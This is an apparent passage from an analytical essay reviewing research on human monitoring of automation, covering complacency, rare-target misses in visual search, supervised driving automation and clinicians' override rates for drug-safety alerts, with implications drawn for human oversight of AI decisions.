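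Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues responded to the simulator study and defended the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept that the amount of automation made no difference in that study but deny that it tested their claim. They have a point, since the theory predicts that more automation improves performance in ordinary work and worsens it in emergencies. If the extra automation did not help operators in ordinary work, they may not have been relying on it, and there would be no reason to expect them to do worse in emergencies.

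The dispute leaves the size of the effect in real control rooms uncertain. Professional operators train for emergencies and use displays designed for their task. People who monitor a company's AI often have neither the training nor the displays, so studies of students could apply to them better than studies of nuclear operators do.

### When there is almost nothing to find

Even the better automation in the 1993 experiments missed one malfunction in eight. The best evidence on what happens when errors are much rarer comes from visual search, where researchers can change how often a target appears while keeping everything else the same. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, roughly as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage.

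| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets were rare, the catch rate fell from 93% to 70%, although the targets were no harder to see. This is called the low-prevalence effect. People stopped searching each image sooner and needed stronger evidence before reporting a target.

Requiring stronger evidence when threats are rare is partly good statistics. Suppose a shadow in an image is 20 times as likely if the bag contains a weapon as if it doesn't. If half of all bags contain weapons, the chance that this one does is about 95%. If only one bag in 100 does, the chance is about 17%, and most alarms over such shadows would be false. In the expected-harm model, a reviewer who becomes more reluctant to object lowers both *d*, the catch rate, and *w*, the share of correct decisions overturned. That may reduce expected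 harm when the missed errors are trivial, but greatly increase it when the reviewer misses bombs.

Some of the misses may have been slips, since people who press "no target" hundreds of times in a row can press it again just as they see a target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder, luggage-like images, people still missed many rare targets despite being able to correct their answers. Allowing corrections therefore helps with slips but not when people stop searching too early.

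Rarity also affects how well professionals detect threats. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Because they were new to the job, the result doesn't show what effect ten years of experience would have.

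In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary breast-screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since radiologists in a clinic may also be busier and more often interrupted than those in a special session. Still, an organisation that tests its overseers on a batch full of errors will probably record a much higher catch rate than it gets on an ordinary day.

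Not every study has found a prevalence effect. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, had 14 radiology staff and trainees read chest images at prevalences from 2% to 28% and found no significant change in accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which describes how well readers can tell diseased images from healthy ones across all possible thresholds for raising an alarm. This partly explains the disagreement with other studies, because a reader who demands stronger evidence before reporting disease will miss more of it, but the area can stay the same. The readers may therefore have kept their ability to recognise disease but still missed more cases when disease was rare.

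All of these people were searching images, not checking an automated system's work. An overseer of a reliable AI system faces rare errors and also has a reason to believe that the system has already dealt with them, so the 30% is not a forecast for such an overseer. Someone looking for one wrong insurance decision in 1,000 has a rarer target than any in these experiments, and usually a less visible one.

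### Drivers who supervise their cars

Drivers of partly automated cars have to monitor the automation, and they have more at stake than most overseers because they can die. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. After a month, drivers whose car could keep itself in its lane as well as control its speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The exact figure is uncertain because only about ten people drove each car, but drivers became less careful with experience, as we would expect if they were growing complacent.

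Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to act when automation fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 76 people on a track. After about 30 minutes of nearly faultless automated driving, the car did not react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) drove into the object while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it until it was too late.

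Cameras and steering sensors can therefore show that a person is looking, but not that they are ready to act. Logs of how long a dashboard was open have the same limitation. The test track may have made drivers unusually trusting, because few people expect an experimenter to let them crash, but half an hour is also a short time to become so reliant on a car.

Professional monitors have failed too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had looked down towards the phone for about a third of the drive. The car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify her correctly or brake in time. The NTSB also blamed Uber for not adequately addressing its operators' automation complacency. About five months before the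 crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

### Is it rational to stop watching?

A monitor can miss failures without being complacent. Someone who checks a gauge every ten minutes will see about 20% of failures if each is visible for two minutes. Checking every two minutes would catch them all, but five times as many looks may not be worth the effort if the gauge almost never shows a problem. In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the research because even a perfectly rational monitor will miss some failures. They argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than the best available strategy requires.

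Schuler's experiments offer some support for the rational view. As participants adjusted to the automated threat detector's record, their checking moved towards a strategy Schuler had calculated as optimal. Telling people how likely the detector was to be right made them adjust slightly faster. But participants received feedback after each trial, whereas a monitor who misses a fraudulent payment may hear about it months later, if at all, and can't learn much from it.

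To separate complacency from rational neglect, researchers need to record what people check as well as what they miss. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, did so with a simulated life-support system in which software diagnosed faults. They worked out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many of those readings participants looked up before accepting it. They could therefore distinguish someone who missed an error after looking up every necessary reading from someone who had looked up none. Researchers using this method must still judge how much checking is worthwhile, because looking up every reading is not always the best use of time.

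In the 1993 experiments, one version of the automation consistently missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, while the alternating version missed four or five on average. People had more reason to check the first version, yet they caught a smaller share of its failures. The comparison isn't decisive, because participants faced no set penalty for missing a failure and may have cared more about the tracking task. Still, this result is hard to explain by a sensible allocation of effort alone.

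A monitor's rational choice may also be wrong for the organisation. Suppose a missed error would cost a bank's customers $1 million, but the employee watching the system would only face an awkward meeting. The employee may reasonably spend the time on other work that a manager will notice. The bank could narrow this gap by changing what it rewards, but incentives can't be the whole answer, because the drivers on the test track already had a strong reason to avoid a collision and were looking straight at the obstacle.

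## What do clinicians' alert override rates show?

Software can make up for people's poor monitoring by watching for them and interrupting only when something looks wrong. Hospitals already use such software for prescriptions, and they have records of how clinicians responded to millions of warnings about real patients.

### From order to override

Prescribing software can check each order for drug interactions, patient allergies and doses outside the usual range, and it displays a message if it finds a problem. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, a drug interaction message describes the interaction and the harm it could cause. It often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs.

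*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors responded to alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. A doctor could cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and leave the order as it was. Anyone who overrode an alert had to choose a reason from a menu, and then a box appeared for a typed explanation. Doctors chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides. They rarely typed anything in the box, and about two thirds of what they did type was nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

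### Ignoring a warning and accepting advice

In clinical alert systems, software checks the clinician's decisions, which is the reverse of human oversight of AI. A high override rate is therefore a sign of distrust in the software and can't be used to measure automation bias.

But people can ignore warnings or accept advice without reading them, so both can become habits. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a new alert at a Singapore hospital campus that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.4 seconds the 60th time, and senior specialists dismissed it about as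 quickly as interns did.

Familiarity explains some of that speed. A dismissed alert came back whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, on average more than 30 times per patient, and doctors didn't need to reread it each time. Still, two seconds is hardly enough to reconsider whether a patient needs a catheter.

A person who approves an AI's actions is in a similar position to these doctors, since a box interrupts them and one click lets the work continue. IMDA worries when people rarely override an AI, while hospitals worry when doctors often override alerts, because in both cases people are nearly always clicking to proceed. Evidence about habit and frequent interruptions should therefore apply fairly well to AI oversight.

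Evidence about whether clinicians were right to override alerts applies less well to people approving an AI's actions. By the time an alert appears, a doctor has usually thought about the patient and chosen a drug. Someone approving an AI's action may know only what the approval prompt tells them. Clicking through without reading is probably more dangerous in that case, because nobody has yet thought about the decision.

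### How often clinicians override alerts

The most quoted range, 49% to 96%, comes from a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. Several later studies fall near the top of that range or above it, but others don't:

- Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed a year of allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama.
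- Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in England.
- Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied a Seoul hospital where messages appear beneath the order and do not block it.
- *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers US primary care practices that had screened their interaction alerts to remove unimportant ones.

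| Study | Type of alert | Number of alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masud and colleagues | Drug allergy | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | All medication alerts | 4,446,730 | 95.2% |
| Bell and colleagues | All medication alerts | 199 | 69% |
| Cha and colleagues | All medication alerts, non-blocking | 2,706,395 | 61.9% |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions | 24,849 | 60% |

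Override rates can differ greatly within one country. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that, in a sample of 46,212 alerts from another Saudi system, doctors overrode only 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit.

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts. In Riyadh, almost 80% of alerts warned that the patient was already getting the same drug. A doctor who wanted to prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several of these warnings. The hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. In Alabama, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts involved the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest involved a related drug.

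Researchers also count overrides differently. Cha and colleagues counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied the same hospital's emergency department and also counted cases where the doctor removed the order but placed it again within 48 hours. In their sample of 382 alerts, the computer logs showed 200 overrides, but Park and colleagues counted 355. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that appeared to have been accepted were therefore overridden. They chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so their rate of 92.9% does not apply to the whole department. But other hospitals that rely on logs may also be overstating how often alerts change what a patient gets.

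### Whether the overrides were appropriate

An override is appropriate if the doctor had a good reason to go ahead. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of which had clinicians judge a sample of overrides against patients' records. The results varied enormously:

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
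|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |
| Risks for older patients | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |

Even these ranges may be too narrow. Poly and colleagues give 27% as the lowest override rate for kidney alerts, but their table includes a study with a rate of 12%.

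Within each study, the people judging the overrides mostly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Park and colleagues' three reviewers had a kappa of only 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. High agreement within a study shows that its reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but different studies may have used stricter or looser criteria.

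A higher override rate does not necessarily mean worse decisions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) found that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that could be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Only 29.4% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. In Riyadh, the override rate was 95.2%, but two pharmacists judged 79.5% of 307 sampled overrides appropriate.

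The Riyadh sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, however common they were. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type raises the share of appropriate overrides to about 87%, which still leaves more than half a million inappropriate ones out of 4.2 million. The pharmacists found that doctors handled allergy alerts worst. Only 62% of overrides were appropriate for ordinary drug allergy alerts, and only 43% for alerts about newly recorded allergies.

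Sometimes overriding an alert is the only sensible response. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder about hospital admission that appeared by mistake when outpatient staff opened a patient's record. In other cases, clinicians plan to deal with the problem another way. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney disease, and for 283 of those overrides they said they would measure the blood pressure again.

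Reasons like this are hard to verify and may make overrides look more thoughtful than they were. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review. Researchers often accepted it, but they couldn't be sure that the doctor had understood the danger or intended to monitor anything. Doctors at Masud and colleagues' hospital said they often expect an alert to be false and select a meaningless reason, such as the default.

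### Overrides and harm to patients

Inappropriate overrides are associated with harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study with 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of such an event were about six times as high with inappropriate overrides (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care.

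The gap in harm rates between unjustified and justified overrides depended on the type of alert. For kidney alerts, the rates were 30.8 and zero. For dose alerts, they were 17.6 and 11.1, so harm can still follow a justified override.

Overriding the alert may not have caused all of the difference. Clinicians are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the prescription is dangerous, and if they judge it from the patient's record, they may see that the patient later came to harm. The figures also include both actual and potential events.

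Harm per override is probably low. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians overrode 57.6 million alerts about adverse drug events in 2014, 5.5 million of them inappropriately, leading to about 196,600 adverse events, or roughly one for every 290 overrides. For allergy alerts, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study that specifically reported outcomes, and overrides infrequently led to harm in that study.

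The habit of dismissing alerts is easy to learn because each dismissal saves time immediately and few lead to harm. At one adverse event per 290 dismissals, a doctor who dismisses 1,000 alerts a year would contribute to an event about every 15 weeks, and might never connect it with the alert.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a checker flags 95% of wrong orders (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones (its false-alarm rate). If a share π of orders are wrong, the share of alerts that are true is:

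0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π))

For 100,000 orders, this gives:

| | 1% of orders are wrong | 0.1% of orders are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alerts | 950 | 95 |
| False alerts | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| All alerts | 5,900 | 5,090 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 16% | 1.9% |

When errors become ten times rarer, the number of alerts falls by only 14%, because nearly all of them come from correct orders. The same would happen if a company used this checker to flag an AI's decisions for human review. If the AI's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, reviewers would have almost as many alerts to check, but only about one in 54 would be a real error, rather than one in six. For half the alerts to be real errors at the lower error rate, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

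Real prescribing software does only somewhat better than 16%. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli et al., 2018) found that the share of alerts that were relevant ranged from 8% to 83% across studies, with most results between 20% and 40%. Software that considered test results and other illnesses did best. "Relevant" is a looser standard than catching an actual mistake, so the share of alerts that catch one is probably lower. The software also missed errors, with a sensitivity between 38% and 91%, so doctors can't safely assume a prescription is correct just because no alert appears.

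People who get false alarms can also learn to ignore true ones. In some experiments, people respond to a signal about as often as it is correct, which psychologists call probability matching. A doctor who acted on 16% of the alerts in the first column without reading them would correct only about 150 of the 1,000 wrong orders, although the software flagged 950.

### Overload or desensitisation?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is *overload*, in which clinicians get more information than they can sort through, especially when much of it is useless. The other is *desensitisation*, in which they respond well to a new alert, then less and less as they get used to it. A hospital could reduce overload by sending fewer alerts, but would have to change how alerts look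 to counter desensitisation.

Ancker and colleagues used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. To test for overload, the researchers compared each clinician's acceptance rate with the amount and complexity of the clinician's work, and with how many alerts were repeats for the same patient in the same year. They used repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts because they couldn't check over a million alerts by hand.

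Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients and visits made no clear difference, so the number of reminders in each visit seems to matter more than how busy the clinician is.

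The pattern for drug alerts was similar but less certain. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had little room to fall.

The link with repeated reminders may arise partly because a clinician who ignores a reminder may get it again at the next visit. Earlier evidence on whether alert overload raises override rates was mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. They also cite a review by van der Sijs and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate across studies.

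To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccines, which patients seen late in the season may already have had elsewhere. This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because none of the six was a drug alert and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been tired of reminders in general when the new ones appeared.

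Studies of override rates over time tend to find increases, though most are slow:

- Légat and colleagues cite one study in which overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, and another in which they rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006.
- In Seoul, Cha and colleagues found that overrides began to rise after a year. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts.
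- Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of alerts asking doctors to refer patients to a clinical study. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks.

The long-term increases in override rates could mean that clinicians became desensitised or that hospitals added less useful alerts over the years. The clinical study alerts are better evidence of desensitisation because the request in them stayed the same.

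Alert fatigue isn't inevitable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 40% in 2020 and 40% in 2024, with no significant change in between. Fewer than 650 of these alerts appeared each year, and each used a fact about the patient that the clinician might not have known.

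### What an override rate reveals about attention

We can learn little from overall rates, as Park and colleagues' results show. They judged that doctors had responded appropriately to 92.4% of 382 alerts, but considered only 28 of those alerts clinically relevant. A doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately to the 354 irrelevant ones, or 92.7% of the total.

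Counting relevant and irrelevant alerts separately is much more informative than a single override rate. Doctors responded appropriately to 13 of the 28 relevant alerts (46%) and wrongly went along with about 2% of the irrelevant ones. They must have been paying some attention, or the two figures would have been similar, but they still ignored more than half of the relevant alerts. The 46% is only a rough estimate, because the numbers are small and the reviewers often disagreed.

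Clinicians seem to have paid closer attention to the painkiller alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but the published counts imply that they overrode only 4% when the patient had not. They seem to have considered whether the patient had already tolerated the drug, though some may have been renewing an old prescription. In Alabama, 70% of the allergy alerts were for drugs the patient had already received. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could safely suppress many of these, but having received a drug doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it, especially where doctors override nearly every allergy alert.

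There is limited evidence that doctors are more careful when the stakes are higher. In the Seoul emergency department, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports override rates of 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least. These figures come from logs, which can miss repeated orders. In Alabama, the override rate was almost the same whether or not the allergic reaction could be life-threatening.

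Average override rates can also hide large differences between prescribers. In the study of kidney alerts, 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average.

A low override rate also doesn't prove that people are attentive. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, and suggested that less training in pharmacology might be the reason. If so, nurse practitioners may sometimes be deferring to the software, which would be automation bias if the alerts they accepted were bad.

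An override rate limits how many errors the alerts can stop. In Riyadh, doctors accepted 4.8% of alerts. If 20% of the alerts were true, doctors changed the order in response to at most 24% of the true ones, even if every acceptance was correct. They may have handled some of the others safely by monitoring the patient, but the hospital would need evidence of that monitoring before counting the alerts as an effective safeguard.

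## Does sorting alerts by severity restore attention?

If doctors override most alerts because most are of little use, a hospital could interrupt them only for alerts about serious dangers. Tiered oversight of AI likewise assumes that people will check serious cases properly if they don't have to check trivial ones. The idea of sorting alerts by severity is popular in medicine. Phansalkar and colleagues call it one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, and *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, published in May 2026, repeats the recommendation.

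Hospitals usually judge severity sorting by how often doctors accept an alert, which means cancelling or changing the order to remove the danger. But acceptance can rise without any change in attention. If the software blocks the order, the doctor has to comply whether or not they have read the alert. Acceptance also rises if the hospital removes the alerts that doctors nearly always override. Suppose doctors accept 20% of 100 severe alerts and 5% of 900 trivial ones, or 6.5% overall. Switching off the trivial alerts raises the acceptance rate to 20%, although doctors treat the severe alerts exactly as before. Attention has improved only if doctors correct a larger share of dangerous prescriptions when they are free to ignore the alert.

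### Two hospitals with the same drug database

The best-known evidence for sorting is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which compared drug interaction alerts at two academic hospitals from February 2004 to February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to severity.

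| | Hospital without tiers | Hospital with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 39,474 | 31,876 |
| Acceptance of the most severe alerts | 34% | 100% |
| Acceptance of moderately severe alerts | 10% | 29% |
| Acceptance overall | 10% | 29% |

Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, had proposed the comparison and explained how the alerts worked. Brigham and Women's Hospital did not sort alerts by severity. Every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override it by typing a reason. Massachusetts General Hospital used the three Boston levels described earlier: hard stops, interruptive alerts and notices for information only. At Level 1, the doctor could not continue with the new order without agreeing to discontinue the other drug. At Level 2, the doctor could override the alert by choosing a reason from a list or typing one.

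The 100% acceptance rate therefore does not measure attention. A doctor who never read a Level 1 alert would also have "accepted" every one. People who cite the result sometimes leave out the hard stop. For example, *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* recommends tiers partly because clinicians at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, but its account of the result does not mention the hard stop.

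The moderate alerts are more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Comparing alerts of the same severity also avoids the problem in the example above, where the average rises only because the trivial alerts are gone. Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted almost three times as large a share of moderate alerts. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a 2007 presentation by one of Paterno's co-authors, suggests that they were less fatigued because they were interrupted less often.

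Sorting alerts into tiers can remove many interruptions. In 31 primary care practices that used the same three levels, Paterno counted 16,603 alerts, of which 77% were Level 3 and only 73 were hard stops. Drug interaction alerts interrupted the 1,510 clinicians who received them an average of about two and a half times each over the year. The clinicians accepted 46% of the Level 2 alerts.

But the two hospitals also had different staff and ordering software, and nobody measured acceptance at the tiered hospital before it introduced the tiers. One known difference makes the result more impressive, because doctors at the tiered hospital could override a moderate alert more easily, by picking a reason from a list. Other differences could have raised acceptance there, so doctors at Massachusetts General might have accepted 29% of moderate alerts even without tiers.

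Doctors at the hospital without tiers also responded to severity. They accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderate ones. Both kinds interrupted them in the same way and required a typed reason to override, so the doctors must have paid some attention to which drugs were involved. They still overrode two thirds of the most severe alerts, which warned about combinations that no patient should take.

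In the primary care data, clinicians also responded differently to alerts within the same tier. They accepted 91% of Level 2 alerts about two similar migraine drugs, sumatriptan and zolmitriptan, but 28% of those about the transplant drug tacrolimus with the antifungal voriconazole. A patient rarely needs two migraine drugs of the same type, whereas a transplant patient with a fungal infection may need both medicines. But some clinicians seem not to have read the alerts closely. When they overrode alerts about the painkiller tramadol with the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, they gave "will adjust dose as recommended" as a reason 27 times, although the alert did not recommend a dose. Paterno declined to guess what they meant.

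### Switching off the middle tier

A hospital can test the effect of alert volume more directly by removing some alerts and tracking how doctors respond to the rest. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, did this in January 2014. Its software warned doctors about drug interactions that a commercial database rated "severe" or "intermediate". The hospital turned off the intermediate alerts, expecting this to eliminate about 75% of interaction alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

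| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders that triggered an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Alerted orders that doctors cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Acceptance of interaction alerts | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Acceptance of allergy alerts | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The last three rows cover only orders that triggered a single alert, because when several alerts appeared together, the researchers couldn't tell which one the doctor had acted on.

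The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% (398 of 19,217) before the change to 3.9% (175 of 4,461) afterwards, but the hospital's doctors may not have changed their behaviour at all. Suppose the earlier period also had 4,461 severe alerts and doctors accepted 175 of them. They would then have accepted 223 of the 14,756 intermediate alerts, or 1.5%. Doctors who accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones throughout would therefore produce the published figures. The researchers could not separate the two kinds of alert in the earlier data, and they acknowledge that a comparison of severe alerts alone might have found no difference.

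Allergy and duplicate-drug alerts are a better test, because the hospital didn't change the rules for them. If fewer interruptions had left doctors with more attention, they should have accepted more of these alerts. Instead, acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same and acceptance of allergy alerts fell, even after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, the type of caregiver and the kind of medication. The test is imperfect because some allergy alerts that had previously appeared alongside an intermediate interaction now appeared alone, so the single alerts before and after the change were not quite alike.

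The change may not have gone far enough. One order in six still triggered an alert, and most of the remaining single alerts concerned duplicate drugs, which doctors had little reason to take seriously. For example, the software counted a repeat order of warfarin within 24 hours as a duplicate. All the alerts also had the same font and colour, and appeared only when the doctor was signing the orders. In Boston, by contrast, tiers changed the number of alerts, how they looked and what doctors had to do. Doctors who have dismissed the same alert for years may not start reading it again just because there are 37.5% fewer alerts.

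Earlier attempts to cut alerts had mixed results too. The Bayview researchers cite two in which the acceptance rate did not change. These results support the overload explanation less than Ancker and colleagues' finding that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them. Both results could be right if years of frequent alerts make people less responsive and a few months with fewer alerts don't reverse the effect, but the Bayview researchers did not follow the doctors for long enough to test this.

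Removing alerts can be worthwhile even if attention stays the same. Bayview's doctors had alerts on about 23,000 fewer orders in five months, which saved them time. But they also cancelled fewer orders after an alert, about 2,900 compared with about 3,300 before. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it is unknown whether the extra 400 or so cancellations had protected anyone.

### Severe alerts that doctors can override

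A stronger test of attention is whether doctors heed an alert about a very dangerous drug combination when they can dismiss it. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) studied a year of alerts at an academic health centre that had recently installed a commercial ordering system. Doctors could now override alerts for some interactions that the centre had previously treated as hard stops.

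They overrode 193 of these alerts (87.3%) and 15,125 alerts for other high-priority interactions (95.8%). Reviewers then checked a sample of the overrides against criteria set in advance. They judged 68.7% of the overrides for the other interactions appropriate, but only one of the 193 overrides of former hard stops (0.5%).

The system presumably recorded perfect compliance with these alerts while it blocked the orders. Once the block was gone, doctors complied with about one in eight. They had not learned to avoid the combinations despite years of hard stops, perhaps because a doctor who relies on software to block dangerous orders doesn't need to remember which ones are dangerous.

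Being rare did not make the worst alerts stand out either. They made up about 1.4% of the 16,011 high-priority interaction alerts, so a doctor who saw one had probably just dismissed many others. Among sampled cases where a doctor overrode an alert and the patient received the drugs, 9.4% of the inappropriate overrides led to an adverse drug event, compared with 4.3% of the appropriate ones.

Doctors accepted the most dangerous alerts about three times as often as the others, both in this system (12.7% compared with 4.2%) and in the Boston hospital without tiers (34% compared with 10%). They were responding to severity, but not nearly enough. In a study of outpatient prescribing described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, severity made little difference to whether clinicians accepted an alert. They were especially likely to override an alert about a drug the patient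 had taken before.

Doctors at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium overrode their top tier of alerts at almost the same rate, but apparently for good reasons. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, analysed two years of alerts about interactions that the hospital classed as "very severe". A group of the hospital's physicians and pharmacists had chosen these interactions from the worst three categories in DelphiCare, the database that Brussels also used. Doctors had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override an alert, and they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts.

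Pharmacists later reviewed 14,320 of these overrides. They took no action on 96.8%, because they considered the interaction irrelevant or the override justified. They made a recommendation on the other 3.2%, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations.

Most of the Leuven alerts were false alarms because the software searched for conflicting prescriptions up to seven days before and after the new one, even if the patient would never take the drugs at the same time. Half of the alerts concerned two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), usually because the doctor was replacing one with the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these anticoagulant alerts and found that the prescriptions overlapped in 88 (1.1%).

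Leuven's top tier therefore covered severe harms but contained few real errors, and the expected-value model predicts that people will stop checking alerts in such a tier. The experts had sorted the interactions by how bad the consequences could be, which did not make a given alert more likely to be true. Doctors were divided over the alert about two anticoagulants, which warns of something very dangerous but is nearly always wrong. In a survey that only about a tenth of the hospital's physicians answered, 36% of those who named a least useful alert chose this one, as did 31% of those who named a most useful alert.

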